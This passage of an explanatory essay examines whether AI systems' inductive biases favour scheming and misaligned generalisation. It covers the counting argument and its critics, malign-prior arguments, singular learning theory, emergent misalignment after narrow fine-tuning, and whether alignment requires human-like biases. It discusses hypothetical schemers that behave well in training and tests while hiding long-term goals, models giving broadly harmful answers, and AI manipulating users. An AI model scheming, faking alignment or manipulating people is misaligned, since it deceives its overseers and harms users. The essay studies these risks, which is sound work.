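Belrose and Pope think the counting argument for scheming fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If we apply it to the six faces of a die, each face has a one in six chance. But if we apply it to every orientation in which the die could come to rest, we would expect the die to often end up balanced on a corner. They put the probability that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

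Hubinger replied that the parody should count programs rather than functions, because many different programs compute the same function, and simple functions have more of them. If a program for a straight line takes 50 bits of a 1,000-bit memory, the other 950 can be anything, so 2⁹⁵⁰ settings of the memory produce the line. If a table of the training points takes 500 bits, only 2⁵⁰⁰ settings contain it, even when we include every possible behaviour on new points. The line therefore has 2⁴⁵⁰ times as many settings as the table. Counting programs thus recovers the simplicity prior and correctly predicts that learners generalise.

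The parody therefore refutes the argument that counts functions, but not the one that counts programs. Counting programs can also favour schemers when comparing goals one at a time would not. If a thousand different long-term goals each took exactly as many bits as the intended goal, schemers would together be a thousand times as probable as a system with the intended goal.

For a real network, we would have to count settings of the weights, and Hubinger accepts that nobody understands these well enough to do so. Experiments on the parameter-function map have measured the probabilities of functions with seven-bit inputs, which are far too small to have goals. A count weighted by measured probabilities would not need the principle of indifference, so Belrose and Pope's main objection wouldn't apply. Without such measurements for real networks, there is little reason to trust either a high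 estimate of the probability of scheming or one as low as 0.1%.

### Do networks have a place for goals?

The division into world model, planner and goal is an assumption too. Belrose and Pope think a network learns many habits suited to different situations, and that its "goal" is only our summary of them. If so, the network has no separate goal component for which training could favour simple content.

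They add that even an explicit objective inside a system may not govern what the system does. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose several plans for an operation, and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Generating more plans would turn up some that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating theatre forever and never operating, but it wouldn't make the system plot against lawyers.

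This is a good objection to treating any internal score as a motive. It is less convincing for systems that developers train to achieve distant results by planning, since a system can scheme without a separate component that stores its goals. Job applicants and politicians often misrepresent their motives, and nobody has found such a component in the human brain.

Belrose and Pope also mention two inductive biases that should make schemers less likely. One is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which limits how long their chains of reasoning can be. That matters less for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because they can spread a long chain over many steps. The other is that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle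 cue.

The second bias may be weaker protection than it seems, because a rare exception changes a rule's output on very few inputs. For example, a function that returns 1 only when all seven of its bits are 1 has an average sensitivity of 0.11, while the majority function on seven bits has 2.2. By this measure, good behaviour with a rare exception can be simpler than many ordinary rules. But real cues would be more varied than one fixed pattern, and recognising them could make the schemer's function more complex.

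The coin game gave a more encouraging result. As a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to make the system go for the coin. Many strange goals would have fitted those levels equally well, yet the system generalised as intended. However, it did not understand its own training, so it could not have schemed. The result shows that a few well-chosen examples can remove an ordinary shortcut, but it gives little evidence about systems that would behave well on such examples for other reasons.

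### Agents inside short programs

A stranger argument concerns Solomonoff's mixture of all computable predictors. Xu (2020) sets it out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* and credits the original idea to Paul Christiano. The laws of a universe can be short even if what happens in it is complicated, so some of the short programs in the mixture simulate whole universes. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of these and realise that somebody elsewhere is using the mixture to make important decisions. They could make their universe output correct predictions for a while, increasing its weight in the mixture, and then a false one when it suited them. Xu calls the prior "malign" because agents with their own aims would control part of its probability.

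The regret bound limits how many large errors the manipulators could cause. A prediction that gives the truth a probability of one in a thousand adds about ten bits of loss, so if some 100-bit program predicts the data perfectly, the mixture can make at most ten such errors. With enough data, the manipulators lose their influence. However, we can't tell in advance when the errors will come, and a single one could do serious harm if a great deal depended on that prediction.

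Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, gives the argument some credence for a different reason. Any predictor of our universe is also part of it, and Wyeth thinks Solomonoff's theory might leave an opening for manipulation by not accounting for this. Wyeth still has many reservations about whether the argument works.

Even if the argument works, it has little bearing on the neural networks people use. The programs that cause the trouble are short but would take an enormous amount of computation. A network does a limited amount of computation for each answer, too little to simulate a universe and wait for life to evolve. Belrose and Pope dismiss the comparison with neural networks for this reason. The argument's practical lesson, if it has one, is that a learner with a purer preference for short programs and no limit on running time is not necessarily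 safer.

### When a simpler but less accurate solution wins

The arguments about scheming compare goals that fit the training data equally well. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) considers a case that is easier to analyse, in which the aligned solution fits the data better but is more complex. It uses singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour.

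The theory measures complexity by how precisely the weights have to be set. With n training examples, the Bayesian posterior favours settings whose average loss, or error per example, is within about 1/n of the best. If moving one weight a distance w from its best value raises the loss by w², the acceptable values reach about 1/√n to each side, so their share of the weight's range shrinks like n^(−1/2). If the loss rises only by w⁴, the share shrinks like n^(−1/4). If the weight has no effect, every value is acceptable and the share stays the same.

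When weights act independently, these shares multiply. A network with four weights of the first kind, four of the second and two of the third has an acceptable region that shrinks like n⁻³, because 4 × ½ + 4 × ¼ + 2 × 0 = 3. This 3 is the local learning coefficient, λ. It works as a count of effective parameters, and solutions in broad, flat regions of the weights have a low λ. If all ten weights were of the first kind, λ would be 5. An ordinary statistical model with d parameters has a λ of d/2, which gives the same penalty for dimensionality as in the experiment with shapes and dots.

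The Bayesian evidence for the region around a solution with average loss ℓ is roughly e^(−nℓ) × n^(−λ). Taking logarithms and leaving out smaller terms gives

−ln(evidence) ≈ nℓ + λ ln n.

The solution with the smaller total is the more probable one. Let the simple solution have loss ℓ₁ and coefficient λ₁, and let the complex, more accurate one have ℓ₂ and λ₂. The posterior prefers the simple solution as long as

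nℓ₁ + λ₁ ln n < nℓ₂ + λ₂ ln n,

which we can rearrange as

n / ln n < (λ₂ − λ₁) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

The right-hand side is the complexity gap divided by the loss gap. If these gaps are 20 and 0.01, the ratio is 2,000, and n / ln n reaches it when n is about 19,800.

| Training examples | Cost of the simple solution's extra errors (0.01 × n) | Its saving in complexity (20 × ln n) | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
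| 1,000 | 10 | 138 | Simple |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | Simple |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | Neither |
| 30,000 | 300 | 206 | Complex |

A loss gap of 0.01 could mean that the two solutions do equally well on 99 examples out of 100 and that the simple one has a loss one unit higher on the remaining one. If developers doubled the share of examples that separate the two solutions to two in 100, the gap would be 0.02 and the switch to the complex solution would come at about 9,100 examples. This is the same kind of trade-off as between colour and shape in Marty and colleagues' digits, except that here the penalty for complexity grows slowly with the amount of data.

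A learner can therefore acquire a simplified version of the right behaviour even when the training data specify that behaviour perfectly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think that human values are especially vulnerable to this, because they involve many exceptions and fine distinctions that a cruder rule could ignore with little increase in training loss. They add that shrinking a trained model to run on a phone, which gives up some accuracy to reduce complexity, could make the problem worse.

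The formula is less reassuring when applied to schemers. A schemer makes no more errors in training than the aligned system, so the loss gap is zero and adding data never reverses which of the two is favoured. If the schemer's λ were lower by 20, every doubling of the data would make it about a million times more probable relative to the aligned system, or about a million times less probable if its λ were higher by 20. The direction of this effect depends on which system is more complex, and nobody has estimated λ for either.

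Developers could try to create a loss gap by testing the system in situations where it seems safe to misbehave, then training it on the results. Hubinger expects such tests to catch some early schemers, but fears that the training would mostly make them more cautious, since becoming more cautious is a smaller change than acquiring a new goal.

### A general method that later disappears

The formula describes Bayesian inference, but people train networks by gradient descent. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) tested for the same trade-off in small transformers. Each training sequence had 16 pairs of inputs and outputs. Each input was a list of eight numbers, and its output was a weighted sum of them plus noise. To predict each output, the transformer had to infer the weights from the earlier pairs.

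In each training run, these weights came from a fixed set of M possibilities. A transformer could memorise the set and judge which members fitted the sequence, or it could use ridge regression, a standard method that works for any weights. Memorising gives better predictions on the training problems but fails on problems with new weights.

| Possibilities in the set (M) | What happened in training |
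|---|---|
| Very few | The transformer went straight to memorising |
| 16 to 128 | It first approached ridge regression and then switched to memorising |
| 182 and 256 | It ended up between the two |
| 362 or more | It approached ridge regression and stayed there |

The trade-off between loss and complexity explains most of this. Memorising a very small set is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression. Memorising a larger set is still more accurate but more complex, so transformers learn ridge regression first. With a very large set, memorising improves accuracy too little to be worth its complexity. Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for the trained transformers, and for those that memorised it rose with M. It passed the value for ridge regression at about the M where transformers began to learn ridge regression before memorising. Above M = 32, however, λ unexpectedly stopped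 rising, perhaps because these transformers hadn't fully learned the memorising solution.

In this experiment, most people would want the simple solution, because it works on new problems. Further training made the transformers more accurate on their training problems and less accurate on others. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that their mechanism operates in real networks. But they call the simple solution misaligned only as an illustration, and nothing in the formula links simplicity with misalignment.

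The results also show where the Bayesian account fails. Memorising is always at least slightly more accurate on the training problems, so the formula predicts that the transformers should eventually switch to it for any finite set. But with 362 or more possibilities, they never switched from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the transformers may have lacked the capacity or training time to switch, or that gradient descent may differ from Bayesian inference here, but they reach no firm conclusion. The comparison also treats further training steps as if they were further examples, which nobody has justified mathematically. And the two main terms can't explain the fall in complexity during grokking.

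The experiment therefore adds to the evidence that networks often learn simple solutions first, but it doesn't justify using the threshold to predict when a large model will abandon a misaligned rule.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

One test case is emergent misalignment, in which training a large language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. In 2025 Betley and colleagues took a model that already had safety training and fine-tuned it on examples of insecure computer code. It then sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Other researchers produced the same effect with risky financial advice and bad medical advice.

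A preference for simplicity could explain why a model trained to give harmful advice about money also gives harmful advice on other topics. "Give harmful advice" is a shorter rule than "give harmful advice about money, and otherwise be helpful". If every training example is about money, both rules fit equally well, so the model should learn the shorter one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

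When a helpful assistant is trained to give harmful advice about money, whether it is simpler for it to become harmful on that subject alone or on every subject depends on what it has already learned. If the model represents harmful advice as one general category, a single change can make its advice harmful everywhere. Limiting that change to money needs an extra condition, even though it would preserve more of the model's helpful behaviour.

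Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of the effect in the training process, the model's earlier state and the data, mainly using two Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion parameters. In most cases, the better a model fitted the narrow training data, the more harmful its answers were elsewhere. They then fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice several times, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They hoped to find a solution that fitted the advice equally well but did less damage. On their largest sets of questions, no run both fitted the advice better than another run and scored more than about four points higher out of 100. We would expect this if the broad solution is much easier to find. But they tried this with only one model and one dataset, and changing the step size is a limited way to search.

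Fine-tuning may instead simply undo a model's safety training, in which case the fine-tuned models should behave like the pretrained model, which never had any. But their typical harmlessness scores differed significantly from the pretrained model's in three of five comparisons on general questions and in all seven on questions about harmful subjects. Still, questions that drew more harmful answers from the pretrained model tended to draw more harmful answers from the fine-tuned models too, with an average correlation of about 0.30. The instruct model's internal activity when given a question, recorded before fine-tuning, also predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning. So which questions draw misbehaviour depends partly on the model's history.

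The third set of results suggests an explanation based on similarity rather than description length. Fine-tuning shifted the models' internal activity on unrelated questions in much the same directions as on the training questions. The directions were most alike for questions whose activity overlapped with that of the training questions before fine-tuning. Similarity alone could produce this pattern, as in the husky and wolf example.

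One result fits the simplicity account particularly badly. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website, using either the answers readers rated highest or the ones they rated lowest. The low-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the high-rated ones caused some too. Good chemistry answers contain no harmful rule for a model to simplify, so at least part of the effect probably has another cause. For example, any further training may make a model forget some of its safety training.

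A more direct test would compare the complexity of the two solutions. Researchers could train one model to give harmful answers only about money, by adding harmless examples on other subjects, and let another become harmful in general. They could then estimate λ for both models at the same loss on the financial examples. If the narrow solution were no more complex than the broad one, simplicity would be a poor explanation of emergent misalignment.

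These experiments show that a language model can extend a narrow lesson far beyond its examples when nothing in the data limits the lesson to similar cases. They are not evidence of scheming, because the models misbehave openly. If a preference for simplicity explains the broad generalisation, the effects of narrow training in good behaviour should sometimes spread as well, provided that the model already represents good behaviour as a single general category.

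## Does aligned generalisation require machines to share human biases?

A machine can extend an instruction correctly without human biases if its training examples rule out the alternatives. When the examples fit more than one answer, the machine's own biases determine which one it gives, so they must be close enough to ours to produce the answer we want. When a machine tries to infer people's goals from their behaviour, the behaviour always fits more than one set of goals, and a preference for simplicity does not settle which set is right.

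### Three things that could match

Suppose an office assistant learns from examples which files to delete. In the examples, staff delete only old drafts and keep only recent final versions, so "delete drafts" and "delete old files" both fit. If the assistant then finds a signed contract from ten years ago, it would keep the contract under the first rule and delete it under the second.

Developers could try to match a person's prior, so that the assistant finds each rule as plausible as a person does before seeing any examples. They could try to match the generalisation trajectory, which is the sequence of rules a learner passes through in training and what each implies for untested inputs. At every stage, the assistant would then treat the contract as a person who had learned equally much would. Or they could match only the behaviour in new cases that matter, so that the assistant keeps the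 contract, though its reason may differ from a person's.

Two ideal Bayesians with the same prior, who interpret the same examples in the same way, will follow the same learning path and behave alike. But similar learning and behaviour do not imply a shared prior, because learners with different priors can reach the same rule once the examples exclude the alternatives. People and small networks followed similar learning paths when they sorted insects, but they might still disagree about rules that the task did not test.

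Users mostly need a system to behave correctly. The path it takes to learn that behaviour also matters if it starts work before it has finished learning, or if its trainers choose their next examples by guessing what it has misunderstood.

### When does a different prior matter?

Under Bayes' theorem, each example multiplies the odds between two rules by a likelihood ratio, which is the example's probability under one rule divided by its probability under the other. If we measure the odds in bits, we can add instead of multiplying.

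As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the assistant starts 20 bits against "delete drafts", the intended rule, so that it finds "delete old files" about a million times as probable. The staff then add telling examples, such as old final versions that they keep. Allowing for occasional mistakes, suppose each of these has a probability of 90% under the intended rule and 10% under the rival. The likelihood ratio is 9, which is worth log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. After n telling examples, the assistant's odds in bits are

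−20 + 3.17n.

| Telling examples | Bits for the intended rule | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20.0 | 1,000,000 to 1 against |
| 3 | −10.5 | 1,400 to 1 against |
| 6 | −1.0 | 2 to 1 against |
| 7 | 2.2 | 4.6 to 1 in favour |
| 10 | 11.7 | 3,300 to 1 in favour |

Seven examples reverse the assistant's odds, but only to a probability of 82%. A person who started with even odds would reach nearly five million to one after the same seven examples.

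If one training example in a thousand distinguishes the intended rule from the rival, the assistant needs about 7,000 examples to see seven that do. If none does, every example has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds against the intended rule stay at a million to one no matter how many examples the assistant sees. A different prior therefore does the most harm when the developers leave out the distinguishing examples, which is likely if they never think of the rival rule.

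Real networks are not ideal Bayesians, so the figure of seven is not a forecast for them. The coin game still fits the general pattern, because a few informative levels were enough to correct the system.

### The case for sharing human biases

People leave most of an instruction unsaid. Someone asked to clear the table after dinner takes the plates and leaves the vase, although nobody mentioned the vase. Such instructions work because people find the same readings natural, and a machine with the same biases would fill the gaps in the same way.

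Shared biases would also make a machine's mistakes easier to foresee. Developers test for the rival rules they can think of, which are mostly rules that people find simple. If a network's simplicity bias favours different rules, it may learn one that nobody thought to test for.

Shallow Review's *Human inductive biases*, an entry in a directory of AI safety research, describes a research programme based on a similar hope. People learn trust, honesty and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), and if researchers understood how, future AI systems might be able to learn them too. The entry puts the effort at about four full-time researchers. One of the results it lists is Muttenthaler and colleagues' work on the similarity of pictures, which is a very different problem from learning honesty.

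Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, considers a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does, guided by built-in rewards. Byrnes would start from two human drives. The first rewards people for thinking a friend is happy, and the second rewards them for thinking someone they like or admire approves of them. Byrnes would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights. An AI with only the first drive might keep everyone permanently drugged, because the drugs would give them pleasure. In people, the wish for approval works against this tendency, because it grows into pride in being honest and helpful and in respecting what others want.

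Byrnes is unsure whether the result would be safe. People's honesty may depend on some chance of getting caught, which a very powerful AI would not face. The AI might also sympathise with teddy bears, or fail to sympathise with humans. Human drives develop in a human body and culture, so the same drives could produce different behaviour in a machine. In Bayesian terms, learners with the same prior can reach different conclusions if they learn from different data.

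Hubinger objects more generally that machines could share almost all human biases and still not be aligned. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes a network that could separate two classes of object by either colour or shape and always used colour. In a discussion of this example, a reader pointed out that a vision system modelled on primates also favoured texture, so the preference may not come from the design of artificial networks. Hubinger agreed that people and networks must share many biases, since both generalise well. But even if they shared 99% of them, Hubinger argued, these would just be the preferences for simplicity that any good learner needs, which do not produce alignment by themselves.

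Nobody has measured the 99%, but the objection doesn't depend on it. The assistant and the staff could agree about almost every pair of rules and still disagree about drafts and old files. The objection leaves open how hard the remaining biases are to transfer. CLIP, the network trained on captioned images, came close to people in its use of shape and texture, perhaps because of its training data.

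### Can simplicity reveal what people want?

One gap in the evidence remains however long a machine watches people. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour. Because people make systematic mistakes, the method has to infer how they plan as well as what they want. Let R be the person's goal, written as a score for each action in each situation, and let p be their planning method, including all their biases. Their behaviour π is then

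p(R) = π.

We cannot work out p and R from π alone, just as we cannot work out two numbers from their product alone if that product is 12.

For example, suppose a chess player reaches two positions, each with one winning move and one losing move. She plays the winning move in the easy position and the losing move in the hard one. The table gives five ways to split her behaviour into a goal and a planning method. The last two columns show what an AI would play for her if it adopted each goal and pursued it perfectly.

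| Split | Her goal | Her planning method | AI's move, easy position | AI's move, hard position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | To win | Good, but misses hard wins | Winning | Winning |
| Fully rational | To make exactly the moves she makes | Always picks the best move for her goal | Winning | Losing |
| Fully anti-rational | To avoid exactly the moves she makes | Always picks the worst move for her goal | Losing | Winning |
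| Indifferent | None | Makes these moves whatever the goal | Either | Either |
| Reversed | To lose | Plans as in the intended split, but for the opposite of her goal | Losing | Losing |

In the fully rational split, every move she makes scores 1, every other move scores 0, and she picks the highest score. In the fully anti-rational split, every move she makes scores −1, every other move scores 0, and she picks the lowest score. The two reversals cancel, so both splits predict the same moves. All five splits would keep predicting her moves correctly however many games we watched.

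We might expect a simplicity prior to reject the strange splits, and Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, recalls thinking at first that it might help. But there is a short recipe for turning the intended split into the fully rational one. Apply the planning method to the goal to find her move in every position, give each of those moves a score of 1, and add a planner that picks the highest score. Therefore

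K(fully rational split) ≤ K(intended split) + c,

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is the length of the recipe. Similar recipes produce the other three. If the intended split took a million bits and the longest recipe 500, no alternative would need more than 1,000,500 bits, and some might need far fewer.

As with grue, this depends on the description language, so Armstrong and Mindermann limit the theorem to reasonable languages, in which these recipes are short.

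They also conjecture that the intended split is more complex than its degenerate alternatives, because it has to record which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended split has to record details like these as errors, while the fully rational split leaves them out because it treats nothing as an error.

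Americans and Indians have explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choices are rational in well-known puzzles about gambling. Some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. So the intended split also depends on who is judging, and the behaviour alone doesn't contain that information.

Knowing how a person's mind works may not settle the matter either. Armstrong imagines an agent that presses one button until someone else flips a switch, then presses a different one. Even if we know the agent's complete algorithm, flipping the switch could be brain surgery that overrides its wishes, a release from a social obligation, or a change in what it enjoys.

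### Replies to the theorem

Preferring simple laws has served physicists well, even though a similar trick works in physics, where we could replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that ever happens. The argument may therefore seem to count against simplicity in physics too. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* helps to explain why goals are different. It discusses general relativity and a rival theory with identical predictions, and points out that no data can change their relative probability, but that this makes no practical difference because either will do for prediction. The choice between goals does matter in practice, since an AI that thinks the chess player wants to lose will play badly for her.

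The comparison with physics weakens the conjecture. The laws of physics are complicated, but they may still be the shortest account of what happens. Similarly, the intended split could be the shortest account of human behaviour, especially if brains contain something like goals and plans. The conjecture depends on whether another split is simpler, and showing that the intended split is complex doesn't settle that.

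This reply doesn't rule out the reversed split, since its length is always within a small constant of the intended one's. Even a small constant can matter, though. If the two minus signs took 20 bits, the standard simplicity prior would make the reversed split about a million times less probable than the intended one. But a language whose basic operation looks for the lowest score instead of the highest could favour the reversed split by a similar amount, and no observation of behaviour would correct this. A simplicity prior can therefore favour one split over the other, but we shouldn't trust the result without some other reason for choosing the language.

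Another reply is to add a few obvious assumptions. A commenter on Armstrong's post describes picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich. The fully anti-rational split implies that the commenter would rather have been stabbed, so one ordinary example seems enough to reject it. Armstrong agrees that any particular split is easy to reject, but expects many other wrong splits to be simpler than the right one. Ruling them all out could amount to writing the right goal by hand. The commenter thinks a reasonable set of test cases would remove most of the harmful splits, but neither has shown how many it would take.

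*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples of human biases are enough for a machine to learn human preferences. Much then depends on whether the machine already has concepts like "mistake" and "regret". There is a reason for optimism, because today's language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about both. But talking is also behaviour, and under the fully rational split, saying "I wish I hadn't done that" can be another action the speaker wanted to take. The machine needs an assumption that the behaviour doesn't supply before it can count the remark as evidence of a mistake.

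People evidently share assumptions about goals and mistakes, because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share priors that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. This is the best argument that a machine must share something with us. But it only requires the machine to share those assumptions about goals and mistakes, which it could get from explicit labels without learning as people do.

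The assumptions also have to be accurate. Standard methods assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, but many people prefer a larger, later reward when both are far off and switch to the smaller one when it is close. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments in which a wrong model of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred goal, and better models reduced the errors. They also note that a machine that only has to imitate people doesn't need to know their true goals. The theorem is therefore a problem mainly for systems meant to serve people's goals better than people do themselves.

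### The case against copying people

A machine with human biases would tend to make the same mistakes as people. Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic program are each wrong about 10% of patients. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about only 1% of patients, and most of the other errors can be caught because the two diagnoses disagree. If the program copies the doctor's biases perfectly, both are wrong about the same 10% of patients, and comparing their diagnoses reveals none of these errors.

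*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) treats the differences between people and machines as complementary strengths. People are good at learning from a few examples and combining familiar parts in new ways, while statistical learners handle large and complex datasets well. Ilievski and colleagues think people and machines can work as a team if the results of their generalisation agree, even if the processes differ. But they report that in many domains, teams of people and AI do worse than the better of the two alone. So different strengths don't automatically make a good team, perhaps because people can't always tell when to trust the machine.

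Some human biases are errors by people's own standards. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice should prefer tea to juice. People who accept the principle often violate it when they face many options, and a machine trained on their choices would learn the violations too. Rodemann and colleagues would rather build in the principle, for instance by inferring the preference for tea over juice from the other two answers instead of asking about it. This guarantees consistency, but if one of those two answers was a slip, the machine can end up with two wrong preferences instead of one.

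They support their case with an experiment on text from GPT-2, comparing two methods of choosing each next word from the model's probabilities. One method scored higher on resemblance to human writing, and the other on explicit measures of coherence and variety. Human judges preferred the second method's text for its coherence 66% of the time and also found it more fluent. This is good evidence that imitating what people write is not the best way to please readers, but it doesn't count against learning from human judgements, because the experiment relies on those judgements to decide which text is better.

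Rodemann and colleagues also mention AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go without studying human games and became stronger than a version that had. But the rules of Go determine exactly who has won, and no comparable rules exist for most of what people want.

Learning about human biases carries a different risk. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, modelled a recommendation system and varied what it knew about its users. They conclude that knowing people's irrationalities is more dangerous than knowing their values, because a system can use that knowledge to exploit people without giving them anything they value. But a machine that infers goals from behaviour needs this knowledge to tell which behaviour is irrational. Gorman and Armstrong would prefer it to learn values directly.

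When developers know which cases the training examples leave undecided, they can often settle them without giving the machine human biases. Adding a few old final versions to the training examples would save the contract, as would an explicit rule to keep all signed documents. The assistant could also ask what to do, which would give it an example that distinguishes between the possible rules, but it would have no reason to ask if it put the odds at a million to one in favour of the wrong rule.

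### How human does a safe machine have to be?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current training methods give AI systems strange, inhuman drives, which would be catastrophic in a powerful system. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts much of this for an AI that pursues its own long-term goals as hard as it can, because even small errors in those goals could be disastrous. But he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and that the motives of such systems only have to produce safe behaviour on the inputs they actually receive. Image classifiers are similarly reliable enough for many uses, even though they can be fooled by altered pictures that would fool no person.

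The comparison is limited because a classifier that mislabels a cat can't do much damage. Carlsmith concedes that people find it harder to predict what a system with alien motives will do in new situations. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to restrain systems smarter than us.

In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith identifies cases where a closer match matters, such as the question of whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. There may be no objectively correct way to extend our moral concepts to such questions, but we still care about extending them in our way, and more examples help only if people can judge them.

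Manipulation is the most urgent of these cases. An AI that understands an issue much better than its users has to choose which arguments to present and how, and the users may be unable to tell whether its choices are fair. It therefore needs a concept of manipulation that extends to new cases as ours would. By contrast, killing people or lying about its own motives is plainly wrong under almost any version of our concepts, so a machine with a slightly different idea of honesty could still avoid both. Carlsmith suggests first building systems that reliably avoid the obvious wrongs, then using them to help with the subtler questions. He worries that the question of manipulation can't be left until then, because those first systems will already be able to manipulate the people they help.

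### What each position predicts

These positions make different predictions, which researchers could test with two groups of systems. They would first adjust one group to human biases, using one of the methods from the work on grammar and pictures, and then train both groups on the same instructions. Once both did equally well on familiar cases, the researchers would test them on kinds of cases left out of training, then add informative examples to the training a few at a time.

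| Position | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The prior has to match | The adjusted systems agree with people more often on the new cases, and telling examples of one kind do little to close the gap on others |
| The trajectory has to match | Among systems with equal final accuracy, those that made human-like mistakes during training agree with people more often on the new cases |
| Only behaviour has to match | The gap closes after a modest number of telling examples, whatever the systems' priors |
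| Shared biases are mostly generic (Hubinger) | Strengthening a general preference for simplicity does not improve agreement on the new cases |
| Simplicity can't identify goals (Armstrong and Mindermann) | Systems that predict people's choices equally well give different advice, and labelled mistakes reduce the differences more than further observation does |
| Human biases include errors (Rodemann and colleagues) | The adjusted systems also copy choices that people reject on reflection |

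Several of these results could occur together. For example, the adjusted systems might do better with no telling examples but lose their advantage after ten. The size of that advantage would then matter less than whether developers could find those ten examples before the system encountered such cases in use. If the examples involved manipulation, developers would also need people who could label them correctly.
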